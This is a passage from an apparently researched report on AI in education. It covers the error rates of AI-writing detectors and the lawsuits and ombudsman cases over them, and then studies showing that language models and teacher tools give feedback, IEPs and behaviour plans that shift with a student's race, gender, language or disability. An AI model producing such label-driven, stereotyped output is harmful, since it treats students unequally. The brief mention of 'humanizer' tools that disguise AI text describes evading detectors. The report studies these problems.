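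*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes two other families of detectors. One uses the same probabilities in more elaborate ways, such as comparing the predictions of two language models. The other consists of classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across the text.

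Plagiarism software, by contrast, finds a passage in another document that matches the student's, and anyone can compare the two, check which came first and look for quotation marks. As Chambers and Kelley point out, an AI detector can't provide this kind of evidence, so nobody can check its output against a source. A high score means only that the essay resembles AI writing in the respects the detector measures. An innocent student can't rebut the score by pointing to quotation marks, so she has to show how she wrote the essay.

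The percentages can mislead too. Turnitin, whose detector features in most of the disputes below, reports the percentage of a text that its software attributes to AI. A score of 100% means the software attributes the whole essay to AI, not that there is a 100% chance the student cheated.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 80 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, so about 10% of its flags fall on honest students. For a detector that wrongly flags 5%, 45 of the 125 flags (36%) are wrong, even though its vendor could truthfully say that it clears 95% of honest work.

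These shares depend on how common cheating is. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate would produce 16 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones. A flag is therefore weaker evidence in a class where few students use AI, but teachers seldom know how common AI use is in their classes.

A vendor or school can also adjust a detector to flag more or fewer essays. The table shows three settings of a hypothetical detector, again assuming that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays.

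| Setting | AI essays caught | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 1 | 2% (1 of 61) |
| Middle | 80 | 9 | 10% (9 of 89) |
| Aggressive | 90 | 45 | 33% (45 of 135) |

Moving from the cautious setting to the middle one catches 20 more AI essays and flags 8 more honest ones. That is worthwhile only if a false accusation is less than 2.5 times as bad as a missed AI essay (20/8). The aggressive setting catches another 10 AI essays and flags another 36 honest ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 3.6 times as bad as a false accusation. A university that considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a miss, which is not an extreme view when the penalty is a zero, should choose the cautious setting and accept that 40% of the AI essays will go undetected.

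Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions first set a "policy cap", such as the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, and then compare detectors under that cap. Of the detectors in their study, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy.

Even a 0.5% false-positive rate adds up over a degree. A student who submits 40 essays would have an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that misclassifies a student's writing once may well do so again. Most students would then have a risk below 18%, while a few would have a much higher risk.

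### What recent tests found

Detectors vary widely in quality. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, all three commercial detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of human writing, according to Chicago Booth. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), BFI's brief on the same study, reports that an open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78%.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 well-known writers wrote before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, and the results may not apply to students, who write differently from established authors.

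*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested detectors on writing closer to coursework, using essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted before ChatGPT was available. Each applicant wrote at least five essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%.

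Those figures count only essays that the detectors labelled as AI-written, and in GPTZero's case only those labelled with high confidence. Both detectors can also label an essay "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, Pangram's error rate rose to 6–12% of applicants, depending on the year. A university that treats partial AI use as misconduct would therefore be relying on a test with a much higher error rate than the headline figures.

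*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) examines how detectors classify human-written text that AI has polished. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 research abstracts from 2013–15. After a language model improved the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–25, the figures were 80% and 49%.

Whether these flags are errors depends on whether the university allows students to polish their English with AI. Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite rather than grammar corrections, so lighter help might trigger fewer flags. When they ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught no more than 4% of them. A student who openly uses AI to tidy her own essay may thus be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

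None of these tests covered Turnitin's detector, so its accuracy could be better or worse.

### Second-language and neurodivergent writers

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) links the errors to low perplexity, since the non-native writers used a narrower range of words. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays.

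Later tests do not confirm this gap for the best current detectors. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false flags were more common for international applicants, or for those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS English test scores. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many second-language students, and a small gap would be hard to detect among so few false flags. But the 2023 figure clearly no longer describes Pangram or GPTZero. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) still relies on it to call detection discriminatory. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin has reported a significant gap only for texts under its 300-word minimum.

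Many freely available detectors are still poor. Park and colleagues ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before 2023, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and six detectors wrongly flagged more than 85% of the manuscripts. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show whether non-native writers fare worse.

It does show that style affects the scores. Each manuscript also had a version corrected by a native-speaking editor, with the same author and content. Editing lowered the false positive rate from 17% to 8% for one detector, MAGE, but raised it from 25% to 32% for another, Fast-DetectGPT.

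The evidence on autistic writers is thinner. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity, so low perplexity doesn't explain the difference. The detector is old, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic. Their result is a good reason to test current detectors on autistic students' essays, which none of these studies did.

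Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering cannot remove such errors. A university usually doesn't know how each student writes, so the detector applies one standard to everyone, including students whose natural style overlaps with AI's. The overlap sets a limit:

detection rate for AI text − false positive rate for the student ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance between the student's writing and AI's. It runs from 0, when no test could tell them apart, to 1, when they never overlap. If d is 0.75 for some student, a detector that catches 80% of AI text must wrongly flag at least 5% of her essays. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how many students write that much like AI. The low error rates in the recent tests suggest that few do, at least among those who write without AI help.

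### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby started at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. He has autism and belonged to a university support programme, and one of its tutors helped him with an essay for a course on world civilization. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him for misconduct, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied that AI had written it but, according to Oelze's report, said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct and generate text.

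Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he told the university that both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. These results contradicted the only measurement the university had, which was a reason to look further. They don't prove that he wrote the essay, since detectors also miss AI text.

On 3 December 2024, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, told Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision, but "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible" unless the student objects again. He advised Newby to reply that he had not used AI. Newby appealed, complaining that he had not had a fair hearing or an adviser. Two days later, Lacombe rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had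 found the evidence sufficient.

Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber held in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* that the finding and the refusal of his appeal were "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She ordered Adelphi to clear his record, but did not award the tuition and costs he had asked for.

When New York courts review a private university's discipline, they ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. Marber found against Adelphi on both questions. She held that Oelze's email undermined the charge. Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby never got one. Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results, and he had decided an appeal against his own decision.

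Marber therefore based her ruling on Adelphi's process. She did not examine how often detectors are wrong or decide who wrote the essay. She even faulted the university for ignoring the output of two detectors, which suggests that she was not ruling against such software. The email is the weakest of her grounds, because Oelze was complaining about the procedure and did not withdraw his accusation. Adelphi's failure to keep the promises in its own rules would probably have been enough to support the ruling without it.

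Inside Higher Ed's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the decision to a federal judge, and the mistake has spread. Newsday, which Inside Higher Ed cited, correctly described Marber as a state judge. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, and its decision does not bind federal courts or courts in other states. A university elsewhere with different rules could win on similar facts.

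### Other claims in American courts

A student with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders is suing the University of Michigan under the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Rehabilitation Act, according to *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability* (El-Yaouti, 2026). She says her disorders give her writing the formal tone and meticulous structure that her instructor took as signs of AI use. Her claim appears to be still pending.

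Her case concerns a comparison with AI output rather than a detector score. According to GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, she alleges that the instructor gave an AI system her outline and his feedback, then treated the similarity between its output and her essay as proof. If that is what happened, it was a bad test, because two essays that follow the same outline will resemble each other whoever wrote them.

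In Palo Alto, California, a father sued the school district after Turnitin attributed 76% of his son's essay on *The Crucible* to AI. The teacher had the boy rewrite the essay in class, which lowered his grade. The Almanac reports that the family submitted nearly 1,200 pages of drafts, notes and other evidence, and alleged discrimination against the boy as a multilingual Asian male. The family dropped the suit on 2 September 2026, after the boy had changed schools (Cartwright, *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD's claims their son cheated*).

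No court tested the family's claim that detectors flag Asian and male students more often. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI. Black teenagers said this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relies on the teenagers' own accounts, and teachers can accuse students without using a detector.

Yale has so far done better in court than Adelphi. Thierry Rignol, a business student, sued Yale after it disciplined him over an exam. Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline* reports that a federal judge, in a preliminary ruling, refused to suspend the discipline while the case continued. Yale had also found that Rignol was not forthcoming during its investigation, so its case did not depend only on how the exam was written.

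Schools could face civil rights complaints even if their procedures are sound. The US Department of Education's *Avoiding Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical case in which a detector flags essays by the only two English learners in a class, neither of whom used AI, and the principal trusts the detector over the students. The department's civil rights office "would likely have reason to open an investigation", according to the document. An investigation is only a first step, and a later administration can abandon such guidance. But complaints still matter because, as in the Wisconsin case, students can't sue under Title VI over unequal effects alone.

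### The English and Welsh ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), without suing. The OIA's *Casework note* tells universities that they must prove misconduct and that the student doesn't have to disprove it. It also says they should share detector reports with the student, weigh the reports against other evidence, and consider whether detectors might be biased against the writing of disabled students or those whose first language isn't English.

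The OIA published six case summaries in July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). One concerned an autistic student who had received a zero. The university's panel had compared the essay with the student's other work without sharing all of that evidence, and had not properly considered the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The OIA also upheld a complaint from an international student who had used Grammarly and believed it was allowed. The university had based its decision on a viva, an oral examination about the work, without showing the student any of its evidence beforehand.

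Another international student said in a viva that they had used Google to find synonyms, and the panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA criticised the university for this and for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers. It upheld only part of the complaint, because the university had reasonably found that someone else had helped too much with the work. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) presents this case as part of a "fairness crisis". The OIA's figures give less support to that description. *System under strain highlighted*, the OIA's review of its 2025 casework, says that AI has not been an area of rapid growth, although students with light penalties may not bother to complain.

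A fourth case ended in a settlement. The university had relied on made-up references in the student's work as well as a Turnitin score, but the OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it rejected the student's earlier drafts and account of the errors. Made-up references are better evidence than a score because anyone can check whether a reference exists.

The two remaining complaints failed. One student had admitted in a viva to undeclared AI use, and the OIA found that the university had considered a suitable range of evidence and followed its procedures. The other student had run a marker's feedback through a detector and accused the marker of using AI. The university replied that detectors do not give conclusive results, and the OIA agreed that the marker's own account deserved more weight. Students accused on the basis of a detector score could reasonably ask for their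 own accounts to be weighed in the same way.

### The case for detectors

Passing off AI work as one's own does the same harm to honest students and the value of a degree as cheating in an exam. The problem is substantial. In 2025, GPTZero identified at least one mostly AI-written essay from 56% of applicants in Isley and colleagues' study, even though applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used AI.

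Banning detectors also leaves people to guess which essays are AI-written. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays by eye. Given one essay that GPTZero had classed as AI and one that it had classed as human, the officers would have ranked them correctly about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for essay quality and GPTZero's classification. An honest applicant whose style arouses suspicion can lose marks this way without learning of it, whereas a detector score would at least give her something to contest.

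Some evidence suggests that instructors who combine a detector's score with their own judgement are usually right. *Communication Strategies in AI Related Plagiarism Cases*, by Ziyanak and Abrams, describes 149 cases that instructors identified with Turnitin's help, in which only one student denied misusing AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because students may admit to something they didn't do to avoid a long investigation.

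Detectors do less to protect honest students against determined cheats. When Epoch AI gave language models five samples of an author's writing to imitate, the three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. In scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more. Detectors are probably best used as a prompt to look at other evidence, with a cautious setting and the same rule for every student.

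### What institutions do instead

Some universities have switched off their AI detectors. Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). Internal documents listed nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% involving AI. A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures substantially overstated, but said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. The dismissal rate is not an exact measure of how many flags were wrong, because a panel may dismiss a case for lack of proof and some referrals may not have started with a detector.

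Others ask students for evidence of how they worked, such as notes, drafts and a document's revision history. The OIA recommends this, along with vivas. It also considers it good practice to teach rather than punish students after a minor or first offence. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* argues for changing assignments so that they produce evidence of learning. TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, publishes case studies of such reforms. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.

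These methods have their own problems. A student who never saves drafts may look guilty. Writing in class, as in Palo Alto, tests speed and memory as well as understanding. The Michigan student says that her disabilities make oral confrontation especially distressing, and the student in the OIA's Grammarly case said that the long delay between the essay and the viva had affected their recall. Universities could avoid the delay, without singling anyone out, by holding a short conversation with every student soon after a major essay, but a lecturer with 200 students would need more than 33 hours to give each of them ten minutes.

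## Chatbot feedback that changes with a student's race, gender or disability

A lecturer with 200 students has little time for written comments, and many American schools are trying out chatbots that comment on an essay within seconds. Vendors promise feedback personalised to each student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) of Stanford University gave language models the same essays with different descriptions of the writer to test how the models personalise their feedback.

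### One essay, thirteen prompts

The researchers took 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14, from a public collection. Half were about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. Four models wrote feedback on every essay: GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta. The baseline prompt told the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments that would "best address the student's needs". Twelve other versions added one sentence to this prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation." Each version produced 2,400 sets of comments.

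The researchers then looked for words that appeared more often in feedback for one student description than for another. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian students with White students, female with male, low-achieving with high-achieving, and unmotivated with motivated. They compared English learners and students with learning disabilities against the baseline.

Simple counts are misleading here. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, the source of the method, demonstrated this with what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion. When they compared each word's share of all the words spoken, common words such as "to" and "the" topped the lists. When they compared ratios, obscure words such as "bankruptcy" did. Their solution was to divide the (logged) ratio by its own uncertainty:

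d = ln[(y₁ + a)/(n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a)/(n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

z = d/√(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a))

- y₁ and y₂ are the number of times the word appears in the two sets of comments.
- n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in the two sets.
- a is an imaginary extra count, in proportion to how common the word is overall, which stops rare words from getting extreme values.
- A is the total of these extra counts for all words.

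Suppose each set has 100,000 words and A is 20,000. If "grammar" appears 300 times in the first set and 150 times in the second, a is 45 and z is 6.4. If "gerund" appears four times in the first set and twice in the second, a is 0.6 and z is only 0.7. Both words are twice as common in the first set, but the difference for "gerund" could easily be due to chance. Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

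They did this separately for each model, then removed function words such as "the" and topic words such as "alien", and kept only words that stood out for more than one model. They then merged near-synonyms and listed the 20 words with the highest z for each description.

Their second measure, concentration, is the percentage of words in a set of comments that are on one of these lists, again ignoring function and topic words. If the comments on an essay contain 200 words after these exclusions and 8 are on the English-learner list, the concentration is 4%. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each added sentence changed the concentration, controlling for the essay's score and topic, the real student's background and the model.

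### What changed

When the prompt described an English learner, the comments focused on spelling, verbs and tenses, and used words such as "evidence", "claim" and "reasoning" less often. GPT-4o's feedback reminded one writer to capitalise "I" and called this "an important rule in English grammar". For a student described as having a learning disability, typical words included "try", "let's", "easier" and "shorter". One comment praised a "great start" and suggested splitting a sentence in two.

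When essays were labeled as written by Black students, the feedback contained more praise, with words such as "great", "excellent" and "powerful", and fewer mentions of evidence or unclear writing. GPT-3.5 suggested explaining how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". When the same essays were labeled as written by White students, they got more advice to avoid the first person and back up claims with evidence. They also got more comments about spelling and grammar than under the Black label.

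Comments for Hispanic students referred more to English and family, while comments for Asian students referred more to respect and academic style. Comments for girls used the words "love" and "empathy" more, and one GPT-3.5 comment mentioned benefits for "girls like us".

| Description | Concentration at baseline | Change with this description | Change with the opposite or comparison description |
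|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | +2.4 points | −4.3 (high-achieving) |
| English learner | 4.9% | +3.8 | – |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 | – |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.3 (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |

The increases in the third column were almost inevitable, because the researchers chose words that were more common under that description. The size of the increases is more informative. Labeling the student Black nearly tripled the concentration of these words, but that amounts to about one extra word in every 53. For English learners, the increase was about one word in 26. A teacher who reads one set of comments could easily miss either change.

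The first row also shows that when the models had no description of the student, their comments were closer to those for a low achiever than to those for a high achiever. Their default approach to teaching therefore leaned towards correction, which Tan described to The Hechinger Report as rather discouraging.

Teachers are unlikely to type a student's race into a chatbot, but they may well leave the name on an essay. So the researchers repeated the test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Black names somewhat raised the concentration of words from the Black list, and names that were not male or not White slightly raised the concentration of words from the learning-disability and unmotivated lists. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the added sentences. The smaller effects are only partly reassuring, because a chatbot connected to a school's records could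 receive the explicit labels without a teacher typing them.

The study has several limits. The prompt asked the models to address the student's needs but gave only one fact about the student, which encouraged the models to use it. A model that receives a full school record might give race less weight. The top words for race and gender also depended on the essay topic. Only 24–38% of them were the same for both essay tasks, compared with 63–72% for learning needs and motivation. A phrase like "young Black leaders" fits an essay on community service much better than one on Mars. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The study counted words and did not test whether students who received these comments would learn less.

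### Tests on newer models

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested whether six models changed their feedback with a student's gender. Their prompts described the writer as John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school. They converted each piece of feedback into numbers that represent its meaning, then checked whether feedback for different students differed more than chance would explain. It did for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The gap between John's and Emily's feedback was about 0.2 for GPT-5 mini and 1.1 for Llama, on a scale where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

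In a second experiment, the researchers left out the description and swapped gendered words inside the essays, such as "he" for "she". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models, while the reverse had no clear effect on any. Some shift is natural because feedback depends on an essay's content, which had changed. That doesn't explain why only one direction had a clear effect, but the two directions used different essays, which may have contributed.

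Feedback can differ between groups without being worse for any of them. Du and colleagues conclude from examples of feedback by two older models that boys got more freedom to choose how to revise and girls got more instructions. Their figures for GPT-4o mini only weakly support this. On their measure of phrases that leave the choice to the student, feedback to boys scored 28.0, feedback to girls 27.1, and feedback to a student with the gender-neutral name Alex 25.5.

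In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) studied whole tutoring conversations in maths, physics and chemistry. Five AI tutors taught a simulated student, and another model rated their teaching, for example on whether they spotted mistakes and broke problems into steps. The tutors' instructions stated the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. The researchers measured how consistently the ratings favoured one group, from 0 (no tendency) to 1 (always the same group), and treated 0.10 as the threshold for a meaningful tendency. First language and immigration background made the most difference. In physics, the score for first language was 0.28 for a DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini.

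These averages ignore which group did better, so they can't show that students with another first language got worse tutoring. Chance also pushes them above zero. GPT-5 mini taught only 150 physics questions, and with so few, even an unbiased tutor would average at least 0.07. A score near 0.10 is weak evidence, though 0.21 is harder to dismiss. A tutor trained in teaching methods had larger first-language gaps in all three subjects than the general model it was built from.

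Feedback from 2025 models thus still changed somewhat with a student's gender and first language, but how much it changed varied a lot between models. Neither study specified a student's race or disability, so it remains unclear whether newer models still give Black students more praise and less criticism, or give disabled students feedback that reflects lower expectations. Disability is worth testing next because *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2025), which compared over 17,000 explanations from nine earlier models, found the least bias for race and gender and more for income and disability.

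### Tools sold to teachers

Some commercial assistants draft documents that matter more than essay comments. Khan Academy's Khanmigo includes a tool for writing an Individualized Education Program (IEP), the legally binding plan for a child in special education in the United States. An appendix to *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a July 2024 audit in which researchers asked the tool for plans for a third-grader who was struggling in maths class and good at sports, and entered the child's race in the disability field. They varied only the spaces in the text and obtained 69 different plans.

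Small-group or one-to-one teaching by a teacher appeared in 81% of the plans for White children, 43% for Hispanic children and 28% for Black children. Timers to keep the child on task appeared in 10% of the plans for White children, 4% for Hispanic children and 48% for Black children. These differences are far larger than one word in 53, and they involve expensive help. But entering race as a disability is strange, and it may have led the tool to treat race as a problem to remedy. The results suggest that Khan Academy's safeguards in 2024 were inadequate, but they do not show how often teachers got biased plans.

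The non-profit Common Sense Media ran a test with more realistic prompts. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), it asked MagicSchool and Google Gemini for behaviour plans for an aggressive student who struggled with reading. It ran the same prompt 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students. The plans for students with typically Black names were more punitive overall. For example, Gemini's plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses", while its plan for Lakeesha called for "immediate" responses.

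Both companies said they could not replicate the findings, but Google switched off the shortcut to the feature in Google Classroom for more testing. Pairs of examples prove little by themselves, because a chatbot can give two different answers to the same prompt. The comparison across 100 runs of the prompt is better evidence. Asking teachers to check each plan isn't enough, because the plan for Lakeesha looks acceptable until someone compares it with the one for Annie.

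### Adapting to a student or to a label

In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026), the lead author accepts that a good teacher might reasonably treat students differently, by leading with encouragement, concentrating on grammar or referring to a student's culture. She objects that a teacher decides this case by case, from knowledge of the individual, while the models applied the same pattern to everyone with the same label. However, Tan and colleagues also cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students and withheld criticism for fear of seeming racist. The models may well have learned this habit from human writing.

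English learners may make more grammatical errors on average, but the errors are already in the essay the model is given, and whether one is worth correcting doesn't depend on who made it. The label "English learner" could justify explaining a rule in simpler English or giving an example in the student's first language, but it can't justify saying less about the argument, which needs the same amount of work with or without the label.

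Disability is harder because the essay doesn't show everything relevant to the feedback. A student with dyslexia might need comments in short blocks or read aloud, and a teacher who ignored that would be teaching badly. But "learning disability" covers many conditions, and the label alone isn't enough to determine which help would suit a particular student. A teacher can also make feedback easier to read without asking for easier writing, for example by keeping comments short but still asking for better evidence. The Stanford comments used simple wording but also included advice to write shorter sentences, and that advice lowers expectations.

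Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers to tell these tools about students' learning needs, but to avoid using them for IEPs and behaviour plans. Sharing learning needs is risky if teachers supply only a label. The instruction "Give one comment at a time and keep the vocabulary simple" is less likely to produce stereotyped feedback than "the student has a learning disability", though the Stanford study didn't test such instructions.

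A student's race does not show what her essay needs. The best argument for mentioning it comes from culturally responsive teaching, which draws on students' identities to engage them, and some teachers want AI tools to do this. But a teacher can connect an essay on volunteering to something the student has done, such as work at her church, while a model given only the fact that she is Black can draw only on generalisations about Black people. Extra praise might still build her confidence. Tanya Baker of the National Writing Project told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students would not be "pushed to learn", which seems the greater risk if praise replaces advice on how to improve.

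### What a school would have to show

American law treats these labels differently, and for disability it often requires adaptation. Schools must provide an individualised education programme (IEP) to children who qualify for special education, and the Supreme Court held in 2017 that the programme must be "appropriately ambitious" for the child. Under the regulations for Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, a school that receives federal money may give disabled students a different service only if that is necessary to make it as effective as what other students get. A school that used simplified feedback would therefore have to justify it by the student's individual needs, not just by her having a learning disability, and show that she could still make comparable progress.

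Schools also have a duty to help English learners overcome language barriers so that they can take part fully in the same education as other students. That duty supports extra help with grammar, but it is a poor defence for dropping comments on reasoning.

A public school that gave a chatbot students' race would face the same strict test as Wisconsin's dropout predictor. It would need a compelling purpose, such as closing a serious achievement gap caused by its own past discrimination, and evidence that it could not do so without using race. A school could hardly provide that evidence today, because the feedback studies measure wording, not learning. Sex classifications face a somewhat less demanding test, but the Supreme Court has ruled out justifications that rely on broad generalisations about what males and females are like, and giving girls more "empathy" looks very much like it relies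 on one.

A student would have more difficulty winning a Title VI claim if the school supplied only names. She would have to prove that the school intended to treat her differently because of her race. She would also have to show that the feedback was worse, not merely different.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 also treats disability and race differently. Schools must make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils, and treating them more favourably does not count as discrimination against others. A school that treats a pupil less favourably because of race has no general defence that the treatment was justified, although the Act allows limited measures to address a group's particular needs or disadvantages.

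A school could gather much of the evidence itself before it buys a tool. It could submit 100 old essays with and without each description of the student, and submit some of them twice unchanged to see how much the feedback varies by chance. Teachers who didn't know which description went with which comments could then judge whether the advice on argument and evidence was equally good. To test the feedback students actually receive, the school would need to know what information about them the product sends to the model, and Tan and colleagues report that most platforms don't disclose this.

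## What GPT-5.1 prefers in teaching compared with what experts want

*How AI Systems Think About Education*, by Daniel Autenrieth, a doctoral candidate at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, examines what kind of teaching a model favours for everyone. Changing one detail about a student can reveal unequal treatment, but it doesn't show this general preference. Autenrieth asked a panel of experts what they wanted from AI in education, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 choose between short descriptions of teaching, and compared the results.

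### What the experts agreed on

In the first round, ten experts from fields such as education, computer science and inclusion research took part in a half-day workshop on the values an AI system needs before anyone uses it for teaching. The workshop produced 48 principles, including tolerance of mistakes and promotion of critical thinking. In the second round, 23 experts rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 9. They then saw the group's ratings, and 17 of them answered a third round of more specific questions.

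A principle counted as agreed if at least 70% of the experts rated it 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. In the second round, 29 of the 48 principles met this standard, and two more met it after the third. The experts agreed on all seven principles about how people learn, for example that AI should help students work things out for themselves. They did not agree on any of the four about emotions and aesthetics: sparking curiosity, enabling "flow" (complete absorption in a task), attending to emotional well-being and acknowledging sensory perceptions.

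"Disputed" is too strong for some of the 19 principles. The median rating for sensory perceptions was 9, the maximum, and 15 experts rated it 8 or 9, two short of the threshold. The other three emotional principles divided the panel more, with 10 or 11 experts rating each 8 or 9. Autenrieth describes two camps, about 45% who think AI can improve the atmosphere for learning and 55% who have fundamental concerns, such as manipulation. Those percentages seem to be the shares who rated the principles at least 8 and below 8, which would put an expert who gave a 7 out of 9 in the sceptical camp.

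In the third round, 17 experts answered a question about how AI should provide emotional support. Only one (5.9%) preferred that the AI give it directly. Eight wanted the AI to recognise stress and refer the student to a person, and eight said both approaches were important, depending on the context. The 5.9% figure is easy to misread, because nine of the 17 saw a place for direct support in at least some situations.

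### 102,960 forced choices

Autenrieth turned each principle into three scenarios: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it. In one scenario, the AI shows several examples and asks, "What do you notice?" In a contrasting scenario, it explains the whole rule before the student practises. The 144 scenarios make 10,296 pairs. For each pair, GPT-5.1 had to choose the scenario it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". Autenrieth presented each pair ten times, five in each order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. A model that always picked the first option would split evenly, which counts as indifference. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of the pairs and split evenly on 10%.

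To get a ranking from these choices, the study used a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had applied to language models' preferences about politics and human lives. It assumes that each option has a utility, a number for how strongly the chooser favours it. The utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, with average μ and spread σ, and the chooser picks whichever option is higher at that moment. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, so does the difference between two utilities, with average μ₁ − μ₂ and spread √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The chance of choosing option 1 is the chance that this difference is above zero:

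P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, adapting automatically to a student's visual impairment has an average utility of 6.62, and asking "What do you notice?" has 5.07. If we assume that each has a spread of 1, P is Φ(1.55/1.41), so the model would choose the adaptation about 86% of the time. It would choose "What do you notice?" over exploring unusual ideas, which has an average utility of 5.17, about 47% of the time.

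A computer adjusts all the averages and spreads until the predicted percentages fit the choices as well as possible. The table shows the scenarios at the top and bottom of the resulting ranking.

| Highest rated | Utility | Lowest rated | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
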